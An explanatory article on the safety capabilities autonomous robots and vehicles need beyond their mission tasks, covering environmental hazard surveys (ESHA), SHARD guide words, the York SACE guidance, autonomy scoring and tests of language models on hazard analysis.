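# Safety-specific capabilities that autonomous systems need beyond their mission functions

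## What safety-specific capabilities are

A safety-specific capability is something an autonomous system must be able to do to avoid unacceptable harm, even though its mission does not call for it. The system may be a robot, a road vehicle, an aircraft, a ship, an industrial machine or software that acts on its own. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives the example of a robot waiter in a café. Its designers have prepared it for customers, drinks and tables, but the café may also have a hole in the floor, children who are not ordering anything, and a guide dog. Although none of these plays a part in serving drinks, the robot has to cope with all of them or it will eventually injure someone.

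The example comes from a 2011 hazard analysis at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that did not go as planned. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team set out to add to a list of common hazards in ISO 13482, then a draft safety standard for personal care robots. They wrote out the waiter's job using hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal down into tasks and sub-tasks and fixes their order. The goal was to deliver an ordered drink to a customer. The tasks were waiting for a customer, taking the order, fetching the drink, delivering it and asking whether everything was satisfactory, with branches for a drink that had run out and a customer who had left. In six sessions between April and June, the team examined how each task could go wrong, using prompts called guide words, such as "omission", "early" and "late".

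The guide words turned up many faults inside the robot, such as a gripper that holds the cup too weakly or an arm that drives into the bar table. But the team had trouble deciding how serious a fault would be, because that depended on what the robot ran into. A robot that crosses the room too fast may only knock over a chair, but the same fault causes a serious accident if the robot hits a child. The guide words didn't help the team list what the robot might run into. The only outside features that came up were those already in the task analysis, so a conscientious team could have filled in every row of its table without listing a child as something the robot might hit.

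### Mission tasks and non-mission tasks

Dogramadzi and colleagues used this experience to distinguish mission tasks from non-mission tasks. Mission tasks are those a robot must perform to fulfil its intended function, and they cover the interactions that designers expect on most runs. Non-mission tasks are whatever else the robot must do to "survive": keep itself ready for work between missions, and act at any time to prevent a hazard or reduce its risk. A non-mission interaction is a foreseeable encounter with a person, object or condition that plays no part in the mission but makes a non-mission task necessary.

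A safety-specific capability is one that a robot needs to carry out non-mission tasks that prevent harm. Some non-mission tasks serve other purposes. Charging the battery between orders, for example, would count as a non-mission task because it keeps a robot waiter ready for work, but it is a safety matter only if a flat battery could hurt somebody.

Dogramadzi and colleagues originally defined non-mission interactions as foreseeable but infrequent, but in a family café, children may well outnumber the customers who order. Children are easy to overlook in the analysis because they have no role in serving drinks, however often they appear.

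A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as the waiter moving at speed towards a person it has not detected. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "hazardous scenario" instead. Each hazardous scenario combines a situation, a relevant state of the environment and a decision by the system. For example, the waiter is carrying a drink between tables, a child is crouching in its path, and the waiter keeps going.

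The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and situations in which the developers intend the system to work. If they describe it too broadly, they may miss details that affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. If its domain lists only "people", the developers may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety. Similarly, an office robot's domain may list "doors" without noting that some are translucent. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, may fail to detect these. The York guidance now tells developers to consider non-mission interactions when they define the domain.

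A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In the York template, the argument divides near the top into two claims, that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe if it ends up outside it. Developers who have considered only mission functions, such as serving drinks to tables, will have gaps in their support for both claims.

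### Automatic and autonomous systems

Long before machines were called autonomous, engineers mostly kept people and animals away from them. Dogramadzi and colleagues use the word "automatic" for systems, such as industrial machines and driverless railways, that perform their mission tasks without human intervention but have no provision for anything else. Either designers shape the environment so that nothing else can occur, or a person stays on hand to prevent or handle it. An autonomous system, by contrast, has no supervisor and works in places that nobody has prepared for it. Examples are a robot waiter in a café and a planetary rover.

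Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that ordinary design practice often overlooks non-mission interactions, and that the supervisor or the controlled environment usually makes up for the omission. Autonomy makes this omission pressing because it can remove the supervisor. If a person watches over a machine and stops it when a toddler wanders up, the machine's specification probably has no requirement covering toddlers, because it has never needed one. Without that person, the ability to stop for the toddler is lost, even though the specification is the same.

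McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, make the same point in terms of goals. A person driving from York to London starts with only a partly defined goal and fills in the details on the way. In an autonomous vehicle, a machine makes those decisions without the understanding of context that people acquire as they grow up. McDermid and colleagues consider this the most fundamental challenge in assuring such systems, ahead of the difficulties of machine learning.

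McDermid and colleagues call London's Docklands Light Railway an autonomous system, whereas Dogramadzi and colleagues would class it as automatic. The difference in wording matters little, since McDermid and colleagues themselves point out that the railway has physical controls to keep people off the tracks and a signalling system to govern the trains, while a café has nothing comparable. Hawkins and colleagues also count a system as autonomous when a person monitors it and intervenes if necessary. It seems best to treat "automatic" and "autonomous" as the ends of a scale. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest a qualitative one, on which a system is more autonomous the more non-mission interactions it must handle without human help or a prepared environment. Each step towards autonomy adds design work, so they expect the chosen level to have a large effect on development costs.

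Dogramadzi and colleagues conjecture from their design sessions, without a count, that non-mission tasks "may well comprise the great majority" of what a robot must be able to do. They applied only some of the guide words to some of the tasks, and they did not expect to build the robot. They also report that the guide words prompted no external features beyond those of the mission, so the many non-mission interactions that impressed them presumably came from the discussion around the procedure. A count would depend on how tasks are divided, since "avoid whatever is moving" could be one task or fifty. Still, the conjecture is plausible for a place like a café, where the mission involves a handful of things and there is no obvious limit to what else the robot might encounter.

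### Autonomy scores that leave these capabilities out

Some measures of autonomy consider only the capabilities a task requires. In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) assign each application a set of requisite capabilities, the minimum for completing the task, and a set of auxiliary ones that make the robot more versatile and robust. Only the requisite set enters the score.

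Each requisite capability *i* receives two ratios. Reliability, $C_{rel,i}$, is the permitted variance of the error divided by the actual variance. Responsiveness, $C_{res,i}$, is the permitted response time divided by the actual response time. The capability passes if both ratios are at least 1. For a system with *n* requisite capabilities of equal weight, the degree of autonomy is then

$$DoA = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{C_{rel,i}\, C_{res,i}}}$$

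If every capability exactly meets its requirement, the sum in the denominator and the score both equal *n*. Better performance raises the score. An ability outside the requisite set has no term in the sum, so it doesn't affect the score.

For driving, Gyagenda and Roth list seven requisite capabilities: control of position along and across the road, control of speed in the same two directions, control of heading, object detection, and local path planning. One of their two hypothetical vehicles meets the requirements for all seven on motorways and in built-up areas, so it reaches their top level, "unconditional full autonomy". The list does not include finding a safe place to stop after a fault or deciding what to do after a collision. For delivery robots, including those that carry healthcare supplies, object detection is only auxiliary, so a robot could reach the top level at that job without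 being able to detect a child in the corridor.

Gyagenda and Roth want to measure how well a system performs a given task on its own, and a minimal set of capabilities is a reasonable basis for that. They also add a monitor that raises an alert when a necessary capability falls below its required performance. But they offer the framework to regulators too, and they write that meeting such performance requirements should be the only condition for admitting a vehicle to traffic. The omissions are serious for that purpose. A high score would show a regulator that the vehicle can drive, but not what it does when it should no longer be driving.

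### Does it all depend on how one writes the mission?

A sceptic will say that the distinction depends only on how the mission is worded. If the waiter's mission is "deliver drinks", the child's safety falls outside it, but if the mission is "deliver drinks without hurting anyone in the café", her safety is included. A road vehicle's mission is even easier to widen, because "drive safely and lawfully" covers pedestrians, failed sensors, ambulances and a driver's duties after a crash. If the mission includes everything, there are no non-mission tasks left, and safety-specific capabilities are not a separate category.

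No ability is safety-specific in itself; it depends on the system's mission. The Bristol group also studied a search and rescue robot whose mission was to find people trapped under rubble, so detecting a person on the ground was central to its job. The robot waiter can serve customers without that ability, but needs it if one collapses between the tables. Gyagenda and Roth likewise list object detection as requisite for search and rescue but auxiliary for delivery. Task analysis does not firmly separate mission functions from safety functions either, since Dogramadzi and colleagues allow that its side branches could include emergency and fail-safe actions.

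But the word "safely" in a broad mission statement specifies only an outcome. Designers still have to work out that safety requires the robot to deal with things like guide dogs and holes in the floor. The distinction between mission functions and safety functions has some predictive value here, because it indicates what designers will overlook. The robot waiter's task analysis did include things going wrong, but these were a missing drink and a missing customer, the kind of service failures that come to mind when designers are thinking about service.

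Dogramadzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in other researchers' published work. One analysis, of a robotic walking aid that can drive itself across a room to its user, recorded no hazards from anything else that might be in the room. Another, of a therapeutic robot for disabled children, covered the child's interaction with the robot but nothing outside the predefined tasks.

The evidence is thin. It consists of one team's partial study and that team's reading of a few others, and the team had a new survey method to recommend. They did not give the broad mission statement to a second group to see whether that group would do better. They also cite an analysis of a mobile robot with an arm, from the European PHRIENDS project, that considered human users and the severity of different kinds of collision, so designers do not always overlook what lies outside the mission. Still, it looks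 like a tendency, and rewording the mission would probably not correct it.

A narrow wording would not excuse a developer either. Under the British legal standard that Harper and Caleb-Solly work from, a developer can argue that a harm was not foreseeable, that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside the scope of the undertaking. They doubt that the last defence will be easy to sustain for a machine in an unbounded environment. For example, a café owner whose robot ran over a child's foot would get little sympathy for arguing that the robot's task covered only people who had ordered.

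### Four families of capability

The capabilities fall into four families, and the waiter needs all of them:

- avoiding people and objects outside the mission, such as the child and the guide dog;
- recognising limits, for instance that a sensor has failed or that the floor is too wet to cross;
- reaching a safe condition when the mission cannot continue, which for the waiter might mean stopping clear of the fire exit;
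- responding to others' emergencies, such as a customer's collapse or the arrival of an ambulance crew.

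## Surveying the environment for what the mission leaves out

Developers have to notice that a robot waiter needs these capabilities before they can provide them. Engineers usually look for hazards by listing what a system does and working out how each function could go wrong. This works well for the functions on the list, but if nobody has listed "notice a child on the floor", the engineers won't consider what happens when the robot fails to do it.

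### The blind spot in functional analysis

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, a guidance page for defence projects, sets out the usual procedure. Analysts write a functional description of the system and divide its operation into phases. For each function, they consider what would happen if it were absent, degraded, wrong or mistimed, how human error could affect it, and what hazards it creates even when it works normally. The Ministry's worked example is an aircraft's ability to slow down on the ground. The Ministry classes losing this ability without warning during a landing as catastrophic, because the aircraft overruns the runway at high speed, but losing it while taxiing as major, because the aircraft may hit a terminal or a vehicle at low speed.

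The example shows how much analysts can learn about a function once it is on the list. But the Ministry warns that "the hazard identification may be incomplete" if the description omits "subsidiary or non-obvious functions". It wants analysts to include these functions, and any that protect against hazards, but doesn't explain how to find them.

Civil aviation has the same gap. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a study for NASA's Ames Research Center, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues examined ARP 4761A, the industry's guidance on assessing aircraft safety. They found that it specifies the hazard table's columns and gives examples, but offers very little help with identifying functions. The resulting lists of functions often depend on which expert writes them.

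In conventional aircraft, pilots make up for some of these omissions. If a crew fails to notice dangerous weather, engineers have traditionally called this human error and treated it as a matter of pilot qualification. Without a pilot, the aircraft itself has to notice the weather, so somebody has to include that in its list of functions. Later testing may not reveal the omission, because the tests check the aircraft against requirements that came from the hazard analysis. Mbaye and colleagues point out that an aircraft can go through rigorous testing and still be unsafe if those requirements were wrong.

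One item in the Ministry's procedure, the hazards of normal performance, could lead an analyst to anticipate the child in the café. An analyst who considers the waiter crossing the room exactly as designed may well think of somebody being in the way. But this depends on what the analyst imagines in the room, because a functional description of the waiter does not cover the room.

### What the guide words turned up in 2011

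The Bristol team encountered this problem with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method that researchers at the University of York developed from a survey of software failures. SHARD has six guide words. The first example below comes from the Bristol analysis, and the others are illustrations.

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Example for the waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The function doesn't operate when it should | The arm fails to move and the drink stays on the bar |
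| Commission | The function operates when it shouldn't | The robot drives off while the customer is reaching for the cup |
| Early | The function operates too soon | The gripper opens before the customer has hold of the cup |
| Late | The function operates too late | The robot brakes after it has reached the table |
| Coarse | The output is plainly wrong | The robot sets off for a table number that doesn't exist |
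| Subtle | The output is plausible but wrong | The robot takes the drink to the next table |

Dogramadzi and colleagues chose SHARD because its guide words apply both to a system's functions and to whatever crosses its boundary with the outside world. They regard these two views as equivalent for safety because a fault inside the robot can hurt someone only if it changes how the robot acts on its surroundings. A complete list of either kind of failure should therefore be enough. This reasoning holds for failures, but either list would leave out accidents in which the robot does what its specification says, such as a robot waiter driving into a child at its specified speed and along its specified path.

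In the 2011 sessions, the team traced each hazard to a fault in some part of the robot, such as a sensor, a motor or its internal map, because that was where they had applied the guide words. The rows on picking up a drink are typical, and they led to sensible safety requirements. If the arm fails to move, the customer goes without a drink but nobody is at risk. If the arm hits the table, it may damage itself and cause further hazards later, so the team recommended proximity sensors. If the door of the storage compartment fails to open, the arm may smash into it and leave sharp pieces on the floor.

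The design assumptions had also removed much from the environment before the analysis began. The team assumed a flat, single-storey floor without stairs, drinks in lidded cups or plastic bottles, and a bar table that either drained its own spills or had staff who cleaned them up promptly. These simplifications are reasonable for a design study, but each relies on the building or the staff for something the robot might otherwise have had to handle, and the guide words gave the team no reason to revisit them.

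Dogramadzi and colleagues worried that such guide words, because they appear complete, could mislead manufacturers, who could then face serious liability for a hazard missing from their table.

A better description of the robot's tasks helps only in part. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) combines HAZOP, an older guide-word method from the chemical industry, with UML, a standard notation for describing systems. Analysts can use the combined method from the start of development, and Guiochet reports that robot manufacturers have adopted it. It brings people into the analysis early, but it still starts from the robot's tasks and its interactions with humans during them.

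In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) used SHARD with UML on a robot that helps people into a jacket or surgical gown. Their scenario assumes that the user follows the planned dressing sequence, so it would not cover a grandchild grabbing the other sleeve. They concluded from their review of the field that no existing technique comprehensively covers the risks of physically assistive robots.

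### Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis

The Bristol team's solution, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), starts with the environment. Analysts list what the robot may encounter, whether or not it relates to the mission, before a conventional analysis of internal faults. Because they can't list every object in every café, they work through a set of categories broad enough that everything should fit somewhere, and think of examples for each.

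The survey begins with environmental features, the background to everything else that happens: the areas the robot works in, their surfaces, fixed features such as walls and doors, and ambient conditions such as light and temperature. A final category, "other", is a prompt to look for anything the first four missed.

Analysts next consider obstacles and simple objects, which have no purposes of their own, and sort them by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes. They divide volumes into things that can't move, things that the robot or somebody else could push, and things that are already moving, such as a ball.

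The last group is agents, which move purposefully. They include automatic machines, autonomous systems (including other robots), animals and humans. The distinction between agents and simple objects matters because an agent may respond to the robot. For example, a dog that has passed the robot may turn round and come back, unlike a rolling ball.

The examples below come from a list that a Bristol student drew up for a guide robot in a care home.

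| Class | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas | Corridors, lifts |
| | Surfaces | Carpet, polished tiles |
| | Fixed features | Sliding doors, full-height mirrors |
| | Ambient conditions | Artificial light, humidity |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Points | Lamps, a noisy vacuum cleaner |
| | Lines | Cables, doorsteps, the edges of holes |
| | Surfaces | Detergent or beads on the floor |
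| | Volumes | Sofas, wheelchairs, things falling off tables |
| Agents | Machines and robots | Cleaning robots, semi-autonomous wheelchairs |
| | Animals | Cats, guide dogs |
| | Humans | Visitors, children, people on stretchers |

Dogramadzi and colleagues classified objects by shape. They reasoned that a list of specific objects would never end, whereas every object has some shape and a robot's sensors perceive it as having one. An analyst using these categories may overlook hazards that arise because the sensors miss an object altogether. For example, the analyst can list the office robot's translucent doors under fixed features or surfaces, but neither category is a reminder that lidar may miss them.

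Analysts record the results in a worksheet with seven columns: a reference number, the object, the details of the interaction, the type of interaction failure, the details of that failure, its consequences and the safety measures. The interaction column describes what should happen in normal operation. Participants in one trial described the type of failure with simple phrases such as "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction".

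Safety measures fall into three groups, as in existing robot standards. Inherent measures are built-in properties that limit harm, such as soft materials or a weak motor. Safeguards are active functions, such as a protective stop. Instructions tell users what to do themselves, such as when to press the emergency stop button.

### A worked row for a child

The care home list's entry on children covers their size, their attention, how fast they walk or run, whether they are sitting, lying or standing, and the chance that they will play with the robot. The illustrative row below, which is not from the Bristol team, shows how analysts could take this entry through the worksheet for the café waiter.

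| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference number | 1 |
| Object | Agent, human: a child who is not a customer, crouching on the floor between two tables |
| Interaction details | The robot is carrying a drink to a table. It should notice the child and wait or go round, leaving a safe distance |
| Type of interaction failure | Failure to interact |
| Details of the failure | The robot's sensors look over the child's head, so it continues at normal speed |
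| Consequence | The robot hits the child, causing injury, and the drink may fall on her |
| Safety measures | Inherent: low speed and a padded base. Safeguard: detect people at floor level and stop. Instruction: ask parents to keep children near their tables |

The instruction is weak because a café can't count on parents to follow it. Low speed and padding would make a collision less harmful, but the robot would still hit the child. Whenever the robot moves through an area open to the public, it must therefore be able to detect a person of any size or posture who is in its path or about to enter it, and stop or steer clear before touching them. The same capability would protect a customer who bends down for a dropped key.

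A different failure involving the same child leads to a different requirement. The robot waiter scans the room for beckoning customers, so if the child waves for fun, it may drive over to her again and again. An analyst working only from the task list would see this as a false order that bothers the bar staff. If the object column includes "child", the analyst is more likely to ask how close the robot should come to someone who may grab it or climb on it.

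### Three small trials

People outside the team first tried the method in September 2011, at a workshop at the Bristol laboratory. A group of four spent less than two hours applying it to the robot waiter. The published part of their worksheet covers liquid or broken glass on the floor, a robot that loses track of its position, and a doorstep. Their safety measures included travelling slowly, recalibrating at every stop, and fitting a sensor that points at the floor. Dogramadzi and colleagues judged the session effective because the group identified numerous safety requirements and could clearly have found many more with more time.

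The participants found the worksheet hard to use and needed the team's help to finish the survey. They wanted clearer guidance on the order in which to fill it in. They skipped the column for details of the interaction failure because they found it difficult, and they had to be told that the interaction column referred to normal operation. None of the published rows has a person or animal as its object, although the group noted that a robot falling at the doorstep could hit someone.

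At the same workshop, researchers from INTRO, a European training project on human-robot interaction, tried the method on a robot for urban search and rescue. None had previous training in hazard analysis. Their worksheet covers burning rooms and the edge of a vertical drop. For the drop, they considered the robot driving over it and injuring people below, and proposed remedies ranging from several kinds of terrain scanner to hooks on the back of the robot and an explosive bolt to anchor it.

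The participants said the method encouraged them to consider issues they might otherwise have missed. However, their notes on obstacles stop at flat objects, and there is no list of agents. Nobody involved, including the supervisors, had enough experience of search and rescue to be confident about the hazards.

The most extensive trial was a 2012 master's dissertation on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student brainstormed the list of features without surveying a real care home, then worked through part of it, with some help from fellow students and supervisors. For example, the robot might mistake a staircase for a wall, or fail to notice it and fall, possibly hitting the user. The proposed measures included a floor-facing sensor, a baby gate, training for users, and a care home without stairs. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge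 some of the assumptions in the worksheets and that the list would not be good enough for a commercial product.

Removing the stairs, like removing the café's doorstep, means the robot no longer needs the capability. *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* takes this approach further. FMEA, or failure mode and effects analysis, normally starts from the parts of a machine, but the analysts started from the parts of a building. They used the method with telepresence robots on the campus of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, mainly to improve building design. Changing the building may well be cheaper for an owner who controls it, but it moves the system back towards the automatic end of the scale.

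The trials show that beginners can use ESHA to produce plausible safety requirements. They don't show that it finds more non-mission interactions than other methods, because no second group analysed the same robot by another method. Dogramadzi and colleagues had said they would expect analysts to complain if their categories were unhelpful. Complaints might reveal that the categories are confusing, but analysts wouldn't complain that the categories had missed a hazard they hadn't thought of themselves.

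The participants may also have commented positively simply because they benefited from being asked to think about the environment. If so, a plain instruction to walk round the café and write down everything in it might have worked as well. Researchers could test this by giving one team the SHARD guide words, another the ESHA worksheet and a third the plain instruction, then comparing their lists with what an observer sees in the café over several weeks.

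The evidence had hardly improved by 2021. Harper and Caleb-Solly report generally positive responses to ESHA at further workshops, including one at the European Robotics Forum in 2020. But the responses were anecdotal, and most participants were academic robotics researchers and students, not professional safety assessors. All applications of ESHA so far had been small or partial.

### Can a survey be complete?

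Dogramadzi and colleagues claim completeness only for their categories and leave analysts to supply the examples. The category "animals" covers a guide dog even if no analyst thinks of one, but an analyst has to think of the dog to work out that the robot mustn't come between it and its owner. The category "other" makes the list of environmental features formally complete without indicating what might belong there.

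They also expected the method to work only for fairly simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places. As tasks and environments multiply, so do the possible interactions, until designers can no longer credibly claim to have identified every foreseeable hazard. A more sophisticated robot would have to recognise unfamiliar features while in service and develop its own safety functions for them.

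Road vehicles already face this difficulty. According to the University of York's *Defining operating scenarios*, a vehicle might meet too many scenarios on public roads for anyone to specify them all in full detail. Developers should keep their scenarios simple enough to cover without losing details that could affect the hazard analysis, so choosing the level of detail is a safety decision.

Harper and Caleb-Solly wanted to defend a survey of this kind in a safety case. The usual approach is to estimate the probability of harm and show that it is acceptably low. They doubt this would produce strong evidence for an autonomous system in an open environment. The calculation depends on a complete set of hazards, so leaving any out makes the estimate too low. Testing can't feasibly demonstrate the very low failure rates that regulators require. Simulation allows more test runs, but if a rare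 event never occurs in them, that may be because it is rare or because the simulator is flawed.

Harper and Caleb-Solly therefore propose to argue from the British legal standard, under which the developer must reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The test is objective, so a developer's good intentions don't count. If a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified a hazard that the developer overlooked, the developer can't claim to have found all the foreseeable ones. To meet the standard, developers must show that they have covered potential hazards exhaustively, defined the system's scope systematically, considered every possible safety measure and weighed the costs and benefits of each. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that the remaining risk may still be too high, and they leave legislators to set the limit.

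The original ESHA gave only weak support for such an argument, because its developers had chosen the categories intuitively, mainly with vision in mind, and had no proof that they were exhaustive. Harper and Caleb-Solly set out to rebuild the categories on a formal ontology, which is a precise classification of the kinds of things that exist and the relations between them. They wanted an ontology whose types covered everything without overlapping and that could represent parts and wholes, boundaries, events and purposeful behaviour.

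None of the ontologies they reviewed met all these requirements, so they chose the closest, the Unified Foundational Ontology, and began modifying it. It divides individual things into those that persist through time, such as a table, and those that unfold over time, such as a collision. They judged this division incomplete and added two more types from a 1970 scheme by the philosopher Zemach. They also planned to include boundaries that exist by convention, such as the centre line of a road, because they can affect how people and other agents behave.

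Harper and Caleb-Solly expected to complete the most abstract layer of the ontology, but they also expected gaps once it was applied to real places. For example, analysts may be able to list every component of a road, including junctions, bends and straight sections, but not every road that engineers can build from them. Harper and Caleb-Solly argue that analysts would at least know where the gaps were. This would help a developer show that no category was missing if someone disputed whether the survey was systematic. It would be less useful to the team in the café, who may have a category that covers guide dogs and still not think of one.

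### Situation coverage

A survey can also guide testing. Situation coverage, a measure that Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed in 2015, tracks how much of a system's environment its developers have tested. In its simplest form, it is the share of defined situations that appear in at least one test:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of situations tested}}{\text{number of situations defined}}$$

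Suppose the waiter's developers define five types of agent, three postures, four floor conditions and three levels of lighting. That gives 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 situations, and testing them all gives 100% coverage. If the developers then realise they left out children and add them as a sixth type of agent, the total rises to 216 and the same tests cover only 83%. The robot is no less safe than before, but the earlier score did not account for children. The number of tests also grows quickly, since one new type of agent adds 36 situations.

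In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) describe a testing framework of this kind for driverless cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They chose road intersections because these have some of the highest accident rates, and focused on encounters between vehicles under different environmental conditions. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of how a car responds to a pedestrian at the same intersection.

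Harper and Caleb-Solly planned to combine the two methods for a driverless vehicle. They would use ESHA to survey its route, and situation coverage to judge when they had tested enough. They also suggested using the survey to choose training data for machine learning, because a system's behaviour is likely to have the same gaps as its training data. This work was still in progress in 2021.

### Hazard analysis with language models

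Mbaye and colleagues found that most software tools for hazard analysis only help users enter and organise their data. A language model could in principle suggest a hazard that nobody had entered. Two tests from 2026 give some idea of how well models handle hazard analysis, though neither directly measures their ability to suggest such hazards.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on automotive hazard analysis, using 3,000 cases from industrial projects. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which a vehicle produces unintended drive force. The model receives a description of the situation, including the road layout, the weather and the other road users. It must describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the risk.

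Another language model graded the models' answers from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. The models did very well at identifying the people at risk, with 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method scoring above 0.9. They did much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to a hazardous event in the given situation, where the best score was 0.200. Leaving out important details of the situation was a major cause of error.

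The best score for assigning the correct safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly placed in the lowest level from 14.9% to 41.0%. This error is dangerous because the lowest level calls for no special safety requirements. Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards and supporting documentation than to assessing risk on their own.

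The high scores for people at risk don't show that a model would have accounted for the child in the café, because the description already listed the road users present.

*Who Analyses the Analyser? (2026)* reports a test of STPA, a method that works from a system's control actions. In one run, the model Claude Opus 4.8 identified 15 hazards and filled in all 156 slots for potentially unsafe control actions, linking each to a hazard and a safety constraint. Of the 156 constraints, 118 cited a reference the researchers could verify.

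A fixed program had generated the slots from a list of controllers and their actions, along with one constraint for each applicable slot, which makes the full coverage less impressive. As with the SHARD table, a capability missing from the list would have had no slot. The model also marked none of the 156 slots as inapplicable, which may mean that it tends to find a hazard wherever there is a slot for one. When models from five vendors analysed three hardware systems, their thoroughness varied more than threefold, so the choice of model could considerably affect what a developer finds.

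Researchers could test for the blind spot by giving a model the waiter's task list, without describing the café, and seeing which non-mission interactions it suggests. It might well mention children and guide dogs, since both are familiar in cafés. But someone would have to visit a particular café to find a loose floor tile there.

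## Deriving capabilities from decisions and control actions

A survey of the environment lists what the system may encounter, but developers still have to work out what the system must be able to do about each item. SACE, the York guidance, starts from the decisions the system makes itself, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and software use to control the system. The methods overlap a good deal, but an example from the York guidance, a small robot that delivers packages around an office, shows where they differ.

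### Breaking a delivery into decisions

In version 1.1 of SACE, issued in July 2026, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to begin by identifying what the system does autonomously, which may not be everything it does. The delivery robot drives itself but can't load or unload packages, so staff have to load it. The developers then define the operating domain, including non-mission interactions, and describe the scenarios that could arise within it. In one scenario, the robot and a person approach the same corner of a corridor from opposite directions.

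Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to miss some scenarios, which is partly why they want autonomous systems to be able to adapt safely to events nobody planned for.

The analysts break each scenario into steps, from the event that triggers it to its successful completion. At some steps, called understanding points, the robot needs information about its surroundings. The analysts write these as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there an obstacle in the planned path?" At other steps, called decision points, the robot must choose what to do, such as whether to slow down. The analysts also note which steps involve interaction with something in the operating domain.

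Detecting an object counts as understanding, and choosing whether to steer round it counts as deciding. Hawkins and colleagues focus on decisions because these determine whether the outcome is safe, even if a misunderstanding is the underlying cause of an unsafe decision. Leaving things as they are is also a decision. For example, an autonomous medical device can harm a patient by not increasing a dose.

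### What is there, what the robot believes and what it does

At each decision point, the analysts list the system's options and combine each one with the real state of the world and the system's belief about that state. The table below follows the York example of a robot that may have an object in its path.

| Row | Is the object there? | Does the robot believe it is there? | What the robot does | Outcome |
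|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Continues at a lower speed | Less severe collision |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Changes path to keep a safe distance | Safe |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
| 5 | Yes | No | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| 6 | Yes | No | Continues at a lower speed | Less severe collision |
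| 7 | Yes | No | Changes path to keep a safe distance | Not possible |
| 8 | Yes | No | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
| 9 | No | No | Continues at the same speed | Safe |

In row 5, the object is present but the robot hasn't detected it, so the robot continues and hits the object. Continuing is a sensible decision given the information it has, so better rules for steering round obstacles wouldn't prevent the collision. The robot needs to be able to detect the object. In row 1, the robot has detected the object and drives into it anyway, so the developers need to correct how it makes decisions.

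Rows 4 and 8 show that stopping isn't always safe. A robot that waits in a narrow corridor may block someone in a wheelchair, or people trying to leave the building in a fire. In row 8, the robot has stopped without knowing about the object, perhaps for an unrelated reason, but it is just as much in the way. An analyst who assumes that stopping is always safe would overlook both rows.

The York example lists nine of the 16 possible combinations of two world states, two beliefs and four options. None of the nine covers a robot that believes an object is present when it isn't. Hawkins and colleagues cover that case in another example, in which a driverless car wrongly believes that a cyclist is on a roundabout. The car stops unexpectedly, and the vehicle behind may hit it. They consider this hazard less severe than a possible collision with a real cyclist.

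A yes-or-no answer about the object also leaves out how badly someone could be hurt. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the same impact may bruise an adult but break a small child's bones. Even if the robot sees the person and slows down, its wheels may slip on a wet floor, so it hits them faster than expected. The analysts need to consider these variations for each hazardous row.

The designers supply the options, so the table may leave out something the robot ought to be able to do. For example, the table for a robot that can't reverse would have no row for backing out of a doorway. Analysts could add a few missing options to see whether they would make any of the hazardous rows safe.

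### Turning a hazardous scenario into a requirement

Hawkins and colleagues would describe the collision as a hazardous scenario in which the robot is following a planned path, a static object is in the path, and the robot maintains its speed and direction. They would leave out the robot's belief because they regard it only as a possible cause. Rows 1 and 5 therefore describe the same hazardous scenario with different causes, as do rows 2 and 6, and rows 4 and 8. The six hazardous rows reduce to three scenarios, and the developers have to prevent each one whatever its cause.

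The safe operating concept specifies how the system must behave to be sufficiently safe. It defines "sufficiently safe" and lists safety requirements for the system as a whole. It may also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits on where and how the system may operate under certain conditions.

The York guidance recommends a standard syntax for each type of requirement. The examples below are for the delivery robot.

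| Type of requirement | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | The *system* shall *respond* | The robot shall travel no faster than a slow walking pace |
| Applies when something happens | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *respond* | When a person or object is in its planned path, the robot shall keep a safe distance from them |
| Applies during a particular state | While *state*, the *system* shall *respond* | While it is stationary, the robot shall leave enough room for a wheelchair to pass |
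| Deals with unwanted events | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *respond* | If its long-range sensor fails, then the robot shall slow to a speed that is safe with its short-range sensors alone |
| Applies only with a certain feature | Where *feature*, the *system* shall *respond* | Where the robot can use lifts, it shall stay clear of the doors until they are fully open |

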